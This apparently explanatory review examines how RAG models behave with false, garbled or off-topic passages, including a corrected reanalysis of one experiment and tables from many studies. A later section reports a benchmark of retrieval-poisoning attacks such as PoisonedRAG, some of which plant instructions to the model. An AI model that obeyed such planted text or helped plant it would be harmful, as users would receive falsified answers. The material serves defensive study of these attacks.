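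The faulty formula also undermines the first version's finding that swapped numbers did little harm while the corrupted passages were a minority, and much more once they were the majority. The settings labeled "none" and "one" had the same amount of corruption, so the curve between them would have looked flat however the model behaved.

### The corrected curve

Fasolino added a true zero dose, a log of every edit, and separate runs with clean passages, irrelevant passages and no passages. The log showed that some edits fell short of what was requested, with number swaps reaching all three passages in only 6% of attempts. The corrected results therefore group the answers by the dose actually applied.

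| Passages actually corrupted | Fooled rate | Adoption | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% (±15) |
| 1 | 35.7% (±17) | 10.8% (±10) | 34.8% (±15) |
| 2 | 54.0% (±18) | 23.5% (±14) | 46.0% (±16) |
| 3 | 72.0% (±16) | 15.2% (±12) | 62.9% (±16) |

The figures in brackets are rough 95% margins in percentage points, calculated from the published rates as if each question had supplied only one answer. The sample is therefore 37 questions for adoption and abstention, and about 29 for the fooled rate, which counts only questions answered correctly with clean passages. These margins are probably too wide, because repeated answers add some information. Fasolino's own intervals take that information into account.

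The fooled rate doubles between one and three corrupted passages, a 36-point rise that is hard to attribute to chance. The changes between adjacent doses of corrupted passages are less certain. The drop in adoption from 23.5% to 15.2% is smaller than the margin of error for either figure.

Grouping by applied dose corrects the labels, but the groups no longer contain the same questions. The zero-dose group is clearly larger than the 147 runs that were meant to have no edits. The system answered 114 of those 147 correctly, so a single fooled answer would be 0.9%. A rate of 0.4% requires a base of more than 220, presumably because the group also includes attempts in which the rules couldn't change the passage. The questions in those attempts may be harder or easier than the rest, which may explain why the system abstained on 31.3% of the group, a high rate given that it got 77.6% of clean cases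 right. A fairer comparison would use only questions that allow all three edits and run each one at every dose.

### Why adoption falls at full corruption

Fasolino's explanation is that refusals replace committed answers. With two false passages and one genuine one, the model still has a basis for an answer. With three false passages, the true answer may be gone, and the passages may disagree because the rules don't keep the swapped names consistent. Abstention rises from 46.0% with two false passages to 62.9% with three.

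A rough calculation supports this. Overall, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to commit. If that share were the same at every dose, adopted answers would make up about 7% of committed answers with one corrupted passage, 18% with two and 17% with three, and nearly all of the drop would disappear. But the share may well rise with the dose, in which case some of the drop would remain.

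The mix of edits probably matters too. The group with three corrupted passages has almost no number swaps, so it consists mainly of name swaps and negations. The model repeated 15.2% of substituted names and numbers but only 1.1% of inserted negations, partly because the scoring program misses negations that the model rephrases. A group with a larger share of negations will therefore show less adoption even if the model behaves the same way.

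These adoption rates count answers that repeat a planted value, whether or not they endorse it, so they don't measure how many answers were deceived. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. With one planted passage in the context, 60 of 100 answers contained the planted answer, but a language-model judge found that only 35 endorsed it. The gap can be wider when a system is designed to scrutinize its evidence. After Dahal and Xiong switched on a defense that filters passages and resolves conflicts, the planted answer appeared in 20 answers that had not contained it before. They read all 20 and found that only 6 endorsed it. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the evidence.

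### What "answer only from the context" did

With no passages, the model answered 83.7% of cases correctly. With clean passages it answered 77.6% correctly, and with irrelevant passages it abstained on all 147 cases. Both passage conditions used the prompt that restricts answers to the context.

The fooled rate, as defined, was 100% for irrelevant passages, compared with 72.0% for three falsified ones. A high fooled rate in this system therefore mainly reflects missing evidence. The prompt barred the model from falling back on its memory, so once an edit removed the answer from the context, the model could only abstain, repeat the falsehood or guess. A system allowed to use its memory could have quite different fooled rates with the same passages.

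Other studies have found losses like the six-point drop from no passages to clean passages. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a large test on biomedical questions, found that retrieval often lowered the accuracy of small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt that allowed the model to use only the retrieved evidence, a prompt that also allowed its memory, and no passages at all. On complex medical questions, the older Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.23 with the evidence-only prompt and 0.31 in the other two conditions.

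However, letting the model use its memory doesn't always restore the right answer. One question in the study asked about the national descent of a Grand Vizier of the Ottoman Empire. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without passages, gave no answer under the evidence-only prompt, and answered "Bosnian" when it could use both the passages and its memory.

The instruction does help, as Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *MisleadQA* when they tested six open models. They took questions the models had answered correctly without any context and added true statements about the wrong year, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015. Telling the models to use only applicable context, and to abstain if there was none, raised abstention on such statements from 12% to 78% and cut the share of answers that took the wrong value from 29% to 15%.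 It also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models were given the correct statement.

Zhou and colleagues found that their document-first instruction made models adopt more false answers. They also tested whether the instruction helped, in a paired check of 500 questions on two compressed 8B models. Even when the documents were correct, it brought no clear gain on questions that the models had failed closed-book.

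Other systems shouldn't be expected to abstain every time the passages are irrelevant. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked three models of seven or eight billion parameters which disease a drug treats. When the page discussed the drug but not the disease, the models chose "Not enough information to tell" in 84%, 75% and 45% of cases. That test was easier to fail because the pages were on topic and the questions listed five diseases to guess from. *Sufficient Context* (2024) also found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Llama 3.1 8B may be unusually likely to abstain, since *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that it tends to do so even on questions that the passages answer.

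### How far the results carry

The closest comparison on Natural Questions comes from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, which ran the same model with the same 4-bit compression. Each question came with five passages and an instruction to abstain if they were insufficient. When none contained the answer, the model answered 0% of 202 questions, much as in Fasolino's irrelevant condition. When one passage supported a false answer and the other four supported no answer, it answered 74.3%.

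In Fasolino's experiment, by contrast, the model abstained in 62.9% of cases with three corrupted passages. The quality of the edits is a plausible reason for the difference. The program in the Natural Questions test replaced every mention of the answer with a name, year or number of the same type and rejected the edit if the old answer remained. Only one passage was false, so no other false passage could contradict it. Fasolino's cruder rules may have produced passages that looked wrong or contained no answer. Fasolino proposes using a model to write the corrupted passages next, and the Natural Questions result suggests that this would increase adoption. But clean edits were possible for only 40.4% of the sampled Natural Questions, and these were easier than the rest, so the 74.3% does not apply to the whole dataset either.

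The two studies also differ in how accurately the model answered without retrieved passages. Its closed-book accuracy was 32.7% on the Natural Questions sample and 83.7% on Fasolino's well-known facts. The finding that retrieval lowers accuracy has little bearing on questions the model can't answer by itself, which are the usual reason for building a RAG system.

The study also has more ordinary limits. It used one small model and only 37 questions, and a program assigned the labels. The ten passages that Fasolino wrote made the evidence easier to find than it would be in FEVER alone. A software quirk also doubled the marker that opens every prompt. This happened in all conditions, so it can't explain differences between them, though it might shift the overall level. The model's 4-bit compression probably matters little for accuracy. A separate evaluation of the format found a loss of about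 one point on standard tests, but it did not test abstention.

### Claims that did not survive

| Claim in the first version | What undermined it |
|---|---|
| Name swaps turn more correct answers wrong than the other edits do. | In three new draws, the fooled rates of the three rules were too close to separate, and the number rule rarely delivered its full dose. |
| Number swaps do little harm until most passages are corrupted. | "None" and "one" were the same dose. |
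| Unsupported answers become rarer as corruption rises. | The measure counted abstentions as supported. |
| Abstention is a useful warning of corrupted passages. | The model also abstains when passages are merely irrelevant, and more than half of the answers that repeat a planted value abstain as well. |

The claim about unsupported answers is the easiest to repeat by accident. The measure compared the words of the answer with those of the context. In the corrected curve, rising abstention reduces committed answers from 68.7% of the total to 37.1%. If one in five committed answers were unsupported at every dose, the unsupported rate would fall from about 14% to 7%, even though the committed answers were no better supported.

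Two of the first version's broader findings still held after the correction. Corruption made the system lose many correct answers, and its most common response to heavy corruption was to abstain.

### Checks for reading a similar paper

1. Put zero into the dose formula, then every other level that the paper reports. If the paper gives no formula, look for it in the code.
2. In the zero-dose condition, look for the number of answers that changed in each direction. The two numbers should be similar, and adoption should be zero.
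3. Find out whether the horizontal axis shows the requested or the applied dose, and how often each kind of edit succeeded. If the paper groups by applied dose, check whether the same questions appear in every group.
4. Multiply each rate by its stated base. The result should be close to a whole number. If it isn't, the base is probably not the one the text implies.
5. Compare the fooled rate for false passages with the rate for irrelevant ones.
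6. Look at the closed-book score next to the clean score to see whether clean passages helped at all.
7. See how the paper counts abstentions in every rate, above all in any rate that improves as corruption increases.
8. Count the distinct questions, and check that the intervals treat repeated answers to one question as related. Fasolino's 1,323 corrupted trials would otherwise suggest a margin of under 3 points.
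9. Read a few of the answers that the program labelled as adopted. If the paper prints none, treat its adoption rate as a count of mentions.
10. Be wary of any ranking of kinds of corruption, unless it holds at equal applied doses and in more than one random draw.

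## Results when passages are garbled, incomplete or off topic

A passage can be useless without containing anything false. Half of its words or the sentence with the answer may be missing, or the retriever may have picked a page on another subject. None of these problems adds the New England Patriots to the Super Bowl passage, so a model that answers "Patriots" has made the name up. A model that answers "Panthers" has probably taken a name that the passage mentions for another reason. These tests therefore measure how often a model invents an answer when the passage contains no false one.

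### Damaged words

Garg and Beck tested five models, from Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion, on up to 500 SQuAD questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the corruption rate. Deleting or replacing words lowered accuracy the most, scrambling spelling lowered it less, and inserting irrelevant sentences lowered it the least. Accuracy fell more on SQuAD than on the two multiple-choice datasets in the same study, probably because the multiple-choice answer options stayed intact. Garg and Beck publish the SQuAD accuracies only as graphs, so the ranking of the four kinds of corruption is more reliable than any single figure read off a curve.

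The printed examples also give some reason to be cautious about the ranking. The answer to one SQuAD question, about the percentage of Egyptians in a survey who held a certain view, is "84%". The software was supposed to protect the answer, and "84%" is still in the passage after deletion or scrambling. But in the replacement example it has become "and%", while "77%", the answer to a different question, remains a few words later, so no model could recover the right figure from that text. If this happened often, it would explain part of the harm replacement seems to do.

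Scrambling the same passage turned the year 2010 into 2100, which is a false date rather than a misspelling. To garble text without creating false statements, a tester would need to leave numbers unchanged. In the distractor example, all the inserted sentences, such as "Frogs catch insects.", surround the question, and the passage is unchanged. The mild effect of distractors may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant text inside a passage.

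### How a model reads through the damage

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called its hidden state, which the layer updates using the vectors of earlier tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector in the final layer. Garg and Beck used activation patching to find out where the damage matters:

1. Run the clean prompt and store all the vectors.
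2. Run the corrupted prompt.
3. At one layer, overwrite the vectors at chosen positions with the clean ones.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how much its score for the correct answer changes.

They did this in most detail on small models they had trained only on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In the first layer of the larger, ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position changed the score about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from patching the last position. The effect shifted in the same order in the large language models, at depths that varied with the task.

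Garg and Beck conclude that early layers handle damage where it occurs, and that later layers collect the result at undamaged positions and pass it to the last position. No small group of components seems to be responsible for this. With 30% of the numbers in a sequence replaced by zeros, the ten-layer model predicted the next number correctly 67% of the time. When they disabled all eight of one layer's attention heads, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws on, accuracy averaged 65%.

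The second half of this account is less surprising than the first, because a model of this type has to move its information to the last position whether or not the prompt is damaged. Patching also doesn't show that the model reconstructs missing words. On SQuAD, it may just copy the surviving "84%". The number sequences are better evidence of recovery, since the correct number never appears in the input. Accuracy on these sequences was 95% with a tenth of the numbers zeroed and 23% with half zeroed.

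### Predicting a failure before the answer appears

Garg and Beck also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the last token's hidden state *h* after the first layer and estimates the probability that the model will answer wrongly:

$$P(\text{failure})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights *w* and *b* come from examples whose outcome is known. The probe's mean AUC was 0.78, which means that, given a random prompt that led to a failure and a random one that didn't, the probe assigns the first a higher risk 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

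Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts would catch 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would fail. These ranges imply that each model failed on between 17% and 47% of the corrupted prompts, averaged over all three datasets.

Some of the probe's success may come from recognising how badly damaged a prompt is. The published AUC pools light and heavy corruption, and a similar probe could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. An operator might still find it useful to detect damage. But the method needs access to the model's internal vectors, and none of the prompts came from a retrieval system. A "failure" could also be either an abstention or an invented answer. Garg and Beck also found that finetuning on moderately damaged text generally made models more tolerant of it.

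### Random passages in place of retrieved ones

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) replaced whole passages rather than garbling their text. The study uses 500 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and a collection of all 20,958 of its distinct paragraphs, split into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens. In 12 of the 56 runs, a program replaced each retrieved chunk with a random one from the collection, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model from 2022, then answered the questions. The table averages results across four settings with two or five chunks in the context.

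| Chance of replacement | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer text in the prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 42.1% | 54.8% |
| 20% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| 30% | 56.1% | 54.1% | 33.9% | 44.2% |

The figures in the retrieval column mostly follow from the experiment's design. Without noise, the right paragraph was among the chunks for about 78% of questions at these two depths. If each chunk survives with probability 1 − *p*, the expected figure is 0.78 × (1 − *p*), which gives 70%, 62% and 55% for *p* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These are close to what Muthyam measured.

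Dividing exact match by the share of prompts that contained the answer text gives 63%, 62% and 63%. The model used the evidence about equally well at every noise level, so the random chunks seem to have done harm only by displacing the right ones. The calculation assumes that every correct answer came from a prompt that contained it, which is reasonable for such a small model.

The study doesn't give a zero-noise result for the same four settings. Its other clean runs are a poor substitute because their average F1 is between 42.6% and 54.0%, depending on the number of chunks, which would make the runs with 10% noise appear to beat clean retrieval. In the one setting that can be compared directly, with five chunks of 140 tokens and no reranking, exact match was 45.4% without noise and 38.0% with 20% noise. Muthyam prompted the model to reply "NOT_FOUND" if the answer was missing, but doesn't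 publish how often it did. The results therefore measure lost answers but can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate.

Ordinary processing can also damage the evidence. Cutting paragraphs into 80-token chunks and discarding the shortest ones lost the answer to 23 of the 500 questions before any search, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks. Retrieving five chunks instead of two found the right paragraph more often (83.4% against 72.6%), but average exact match fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. In the worst case, 81.8% of the prompts contained the answer text, but exact match was 19.6%. Muthyam suspects an overloaded or truncated prompt. Truncation seems likely, since the model accepted only 512 tokens and the question came after the context, so truncation would remove the question.

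Larger models can fit more passages, but not all of them benefit from the extra ones. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared many combinations of retriever and model and found that some models improved with more passages while others got worse, depending mainly on how well they handled noise.

### When the retrieved passages lack the answer

Retrieval often fails without any tampering. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of the 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions. For 32% of the questions, none of the five passages contained the answer text. Park and Lee told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases and sorted the responses into three groups.

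| Model | Abstained | Gave the reference answer anyway | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 4.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 25.7% | 1.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.4% | 2.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.8% | 3.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 2.0% | 53.9% |

The last column, which Park and Lee call hallucination, counts answers that don't match the key, out of the roughly 1,150 questions without the answer text. These models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But the table shows that when a model fails to abstain, it rarely gives a correct answer from memory.

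A high abstention rate can also be misleading. Gemma replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose passages contained the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2 7B, so part of Gemma's good result may come from a general tendency to abstain. A test of whether models abstain when the answer is missing therefore needs a matching set of answerable questions with the same prompt.

Searching for the answer text is a rough way to tell whether a question is answerable. *Sufficient Context* proposes a definition that doesn't need the reference answer. A context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

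To apply the definition automatically, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult question-context pairs, some from Natural Questions. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of them. Labels based on searching the context for the reference answer matched on 81% and missed about a quarter of the contexts that people considered sufficient. Some of the "hallucinations" in Park and Lee's table may therefore be answers that the passages supported in other words.

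Under this definition, our paragraph with "Patriots" swapped in is sufficient because it supports a definite answer, even though that answer is false. The paragraph becomes insufficient if the tester deletes the name, or if the paragraph names both teams and gives no way to choose between them. Testers can therefore use sufficiency labels to check that a deletion worked, but not to detect a falsehood.

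On three other question sets, *Sufficient Context* found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, far above the 0.1% to 4.7% in Park and Lee's table. Its models were mostly stronger, and its definition of insufficient context is broader, since such a context may still contain the right answer or most of the clues to it. Some correct answers remained even after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer closed-book, so an incomplete passage can evidently help a model guess correctly. Such guesses still count as unsupported under the follow-the-context policy.

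Even when documents are complete and undamaged, users ask about things they don't cover. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on synthetic documents. A program had generated the documents from a database, so it was possible to determine exactly which facts were absent. Some questions asked about entities that appeared in none of the documents, and others about details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to these trap questions counted as invented.

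GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers, 1.19% of the trap questions, with a context of 32,000 tokens. The median model invented answers to about 25% of them. Each figure in the table is the model's best across several settings. "Facts found" is its accuracy on questions that a single document answers.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Invented, 32,000 tokens | Invented, 128,000 tokens | Invented, 200,000 tokens |
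|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers nearly 15 times as often. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference. The two Llama rows also suggest that model family mattered more than size.

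The 1.19% is a share of the trap questions, although the study's conclusion describes it as a share of answers. If one question in twenty had no answer in the documents, that rate would add invented answers to about 0.06% of all questions, and the median model's rate would add them to about 1.3%. The 1.19% is also the lowest result across several temperatures and types of hardware. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 had rates of 1.6% and 1.9% on two kinds of chip. Roig tested open-weight models available at the end of 2025, so the results don't cover proprietary models or newer ones.

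### Off-topic passages next to the right one

If the right passage is in the context, the model only has to ignore the rest. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how hard a given passage is to ignore. They showed a model the question *q* with one irrelevant passage *p*, told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer, and computed

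$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

For the Super Bowl question, a passage on photosynthesis should score near 0, while one about a different Super Bowl could score near 1 because it names an AFC champion. The measure counts any answer as distraction, even a correct one the model gives from memory, so it is better for ranking passages on the same question than for estimating an error rate.

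They then put the irrelevant passage next to the correct one for questions from Natural Questions. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones above 0.8. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
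| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 11 points, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score also fell. Passages that distracted one model tended to distract others.

Amiraz and colleagues took some distractors from search results and had a language model write others, including passages that mention a wrong answer only to reject it. In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor says it is a misconception that the film was *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". Of the passages the language model wrote, those that only covered a related topic distracted models least.

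Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second program that reorders the results by relevance, made the irrelevant passages that remained at the top even more distracting. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage that looks relevant enough to rank highly will often mislead the model. Experiments that use random passages, such as Muthyam's, therefore probably understate the harm from real retrieval errors.

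In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put ten passages in the context and replaced between none and all of the good ones with a mix of four kinds of noise. Two kinds contain nothing false. "Irrelevant" passages come from another question's Wikipedia page, and "inconsequential" ones come from the right page but don't reveal the answer. The other two kinds include false statements, so the results below for the mix only partly reflect the corruption this section covers. Each cell gives the correctness score and then the abstention rate for 1,584 questions from Natural Questions.

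| Noisy passages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 / 2.4 | 72.7 / 13.8 | 81.9 / 6.8 | 84.3 / 9.3 |
| 50% | 73.9 / 2.7 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 75.0 / 5.4 | 79.8 / 8.8 |
| 90% | 44.9 / 4.7 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 58.8 / 8.3 | 52.2 / 25.4 |
| 100% | 18.0 / 5.9 | 7.4 / 45.2 | 28.9 / 16.8 | 14.2 / 45.3 |
| No passages at all | 36.8 / 14.8 | 16.3 / 65.6 | 54.8 / 7.2 | 41.2 / 34.7 |

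GPT-4 assigned the correctness scores and could give partial credit, so they are not exactly shares of correct answers. All four models did worse with ten noisy passages than with none, and their scores fell steeply only once more than half the passages were noisy. When Zhang and colleagues tested each kind of noise separately, irrelevant passages did the least harm. Only passages with a swapped answer caused a severe drop before noise made up about 90% of the context, or nine passages out of ten.

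Noise may do more harm in real systems than in this test, because the good passages in the test are reworded versions of the same evidence. At 50% noise, the model still receives the true answer five times. In a real search, losing half of the useful passages could remove the only one with the answer.

### What makes a model invent an answer

Llama 3.1 8B's results varied widely across several of these tests. It always abstained when Fasolino gave it irrelevant passages and when none of the five passages in the Natural Questions test contained the answer. But in Roig's test it invented answers to at least 40% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens. The prompts differed, which could explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is that a long set of similar documents is full of names, dates and amounts of the right type, while three sentences on another subject contain hardly anything that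 looks like an answer.

Park and Lee's results support this explanation. They took questions on which a model had correctly abstained and added another passage that didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini still abstained in 92.9% of cases when the added passage was random and in 84.6% when it covered a similar subject, such as the first Fields Medal for a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics. Llama 2 70B still abstained in 85.1% and 68.4% of cases, respectively. Related passages did less harm when the context also contained the true answer. GPT-4o mini then kept 90.9% of its correct responses, and Llama 2 70B kept 91.2%.

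Whether bad passages make abstention more or less frequent also depends on the model. In the *Magic Mushroom* results, the two smaller models abstained less often with ten noisy passages than with none. Qwen2.5 7B went from 65.6% to 45.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 14.8% to 5.9%. The two larger models abstained more often. The smaller models may have treated the presence of text as a sign that an answer was available, while the larger ones may have been better at detecting that it wasn't. This is a guess, because the results cover only four models and the noise included false statements.

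The result of a deletion test can therefore depend on what remains in the passage. If the tester removes "Denver Broncos" but leaves "defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers", the model still has a team name to pick. Running a second version without any team names would show how many wrong answers depend on the remaining names. The scoring program should also record whether each wrong answer appears in the context. "Panthers" would be a reading error that better passage selection might prevent, whereas "Patriots", which appears nowhere in the context, would have come from the model itself.

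### When one passage contradicts the others

Park and Lee also took questions whose passages contained the true answer and added one passage with a false answer. Under one prompt, the model had to report any conflict it found. Under an ordinary prompt, they looked at questions the model had answered correctly before they added the false passage. These are the results for Natural Questions.

| Model | Reported the conflict when told to | Kept the correct answer | Switched to the planted answer | Gave some other response |
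|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.9% | 68.3% | 25.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.0% | 57.9% | 33.5% | 8.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.7% | 74.0% | 18.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 6.7% | 82.6% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% | 74.8% | 16.1% | 9.0% |

Models that were good at reporting conflicts were not always good at resisting false answers. Qwen1.5 72B reported the fewest conflicts but kept the most correct answers, while Gemma was among the best at reporting conflicts but switched answers most often. Detection rates were low compared with FaithEval, where GPT-4o reported 96% of the contradictions on Natural Questions. This may be because GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, and because FaithEval showed it just two versions of one passage. Park and Lee hid the false passage among five retrieved ones, which is closer to what a RAG system receives.

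## Results when more of the passages are false

A retriever may return anything from one false passage among many true ones to only false passages, so testers vary the number of false passages to see how the answers change. No published study seems to have tested both SQuAD and Natural Questions at the same levels of corruption and reported hallucination rates for both. The curves below therefore come from separate studies with different models, prompts and ways of counting. The closest to a shared protocol is a benchmark of attacks that covers both datasets at three levels of true evidence.

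### The same attacks on SQuAD and Natural Questions

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted false texts in a collection of 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions and one of more than 5 million for SQuAD. They targeted 100 questions per dataset, chose a wrong answer for each, and excluded questions for which the system already gave that answer. The retriever passed five texts to GPT-4o-mini, and a language model judged whether the reply gave the correct answer or the chosen wrong one.

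They then repeated the attacks after adding more texts that support the correct answer, five per question in one version of the collection and 30 in another. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that plants false statements and is now a common baseline.

| Dataset | True texts added per question | False texts among the five retrieved | Planted answer | Correct answer | Neither |
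|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0 | 4.8 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| SQuAD | 5 | 2.2 | 21% | 52% | 27% |
| SQuAD | 30 | 0.6 | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 4.8 | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 2.4 | 11% | 65% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 30 | 1.0 | 3% | 89% | 8% |

The third column is recalculated from a published retrieval score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that were false with the share of planted texts that the search found. On another dataset the score reached its maximum of 1.00, which is possible only if the number of planted texts equals the number retrieved. With five texts planted and five retrieved, multiplying the score by five gives the average number of false texts in the context.

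The other attacks followed the same pattern. On the original SQuAD collection, most of the seven targeted attacks succeeded on more than 90% of questions. With five true texts added, most succeeded on 10 to 24%, and with 30 added, on less than 5%. On Natural Questions, success rates were between 51% and 97% before true texts were added. One attack remained much more effective than the rest, succeeding on 65% of SQuAD questions with five true texts added and 33% with 30. Its rates on Natural Questions were 50% and 20%. Two of the seven attacks plant an instruction to the model instead of a false statement, so their success rates are weak evidence of how a model weighs false evidence.

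These attack success rates can't be converted into hallucination rates. With five true texts added, about a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor the planted one. The share of false answers on SQuAD could be anywhere from 21%, if all the remaining answers were abstentions or reports of a conflict, to 48%, if they were all other wrong answers.

### Why the ratio of false to true evidence matters

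In the original Natural Questions collection, usually only one of the five passages retrieved without an attack gives the correct answer. Chen and colleagues earlier found a similar rate, about one passage in six. The planted texts therefore compete with little true evidence. Retrieving more passages didn't help much because, as Zhang and colleagues found, the additional ones were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, retrieving more passages brought in more false texts, but most attacks became no more successful because the context also contained many correct answers.

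The added true texts both contradicted the false texts and pushed them out of the top five. On SQuAD, the average number of false texts in the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.2 and then to 0.6, so these results don't show how much contradiction alone would have helped. The researchers had also written the true texts to rank highly in the search, so an operator who adds ordinary documents on the same subjects shouldn't expect as much protection.

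With the same number of false texts (4.8), the planted answer appeared in 91% of answers to SQuAD questions but only 62% of answers to Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini may be able to answer more of the Natural Questions without the passages, since those questions came from Google searches, while SQuAD questions often concern small details of one paragraph. The benchmark has no closed-book condition that would show whether this is the reason.

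The success rate also depended on the quality of the planted texts. When Zhang and colleagues had other language models write them, the success rate on Natural Questions rose from 62% to between 73% and 84%, while the context still held nearly five false texts on average. Success rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare even when the number of false passages is the same.

Some planted answers on Natural Questions may be correct. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which compares several kinds of RAG system under attack, started with about 1,070 questions and dropped 229 because the supposedly wrong answer was also plausibly correct. Another 110 had partial overlap. A tester who keeps such questions can count a correct answer as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues' screening removes some of these questions, because it excludes any that the system already answered with the planted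 value.

### Zero, one, two or three false passages out of three

Yigit-Sert fixed the number of passages at three and replaced true ones with false ones. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false passages in an encyclopedic tone to contradict the correct answer. Yigit-Sert prompted the answering model to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. The questions came from TruthfulQA, and the override rate covers only those the model had answered correctly without passages.

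| False passages of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| 1 | 0.419 (31 of 74) | 0.479 (23 of 48) |
| 2 | 0.459 (34 of 74) | 0.583 (28 of 48) |
| 3 | 0.568 (42 of 74) | 0.563 (27 of 48) |

The counts are recalculated from the rates. The study gives 49 known questions for Llama, but its rates only fit 48.

The first row is a serious problem, since both models lost more than a third of their known answers even with the automatically chosen clean passages. With three false passages, GPT-4o lost 14 more answers than in the clean row, or 19 percentage points, and Llama lost seven more, or 15 points. GPT-4o's rate of 0.568 with three false passages therefore overstates how much of its knowledge the falsehoods overrode.

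Each additional false passage changed accuracy only slightly. Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama at two false passages, but that break is a drop of five correct answers, and Llama got one more question right when the third passage was also false. A Cochran's Q test, which compares results for the same questions across several conditions, found that accuracy differed among the four conditions (p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for Llama). This is good evidence that false passages lowered accuracy, but it doesn't show where a threshold lies.

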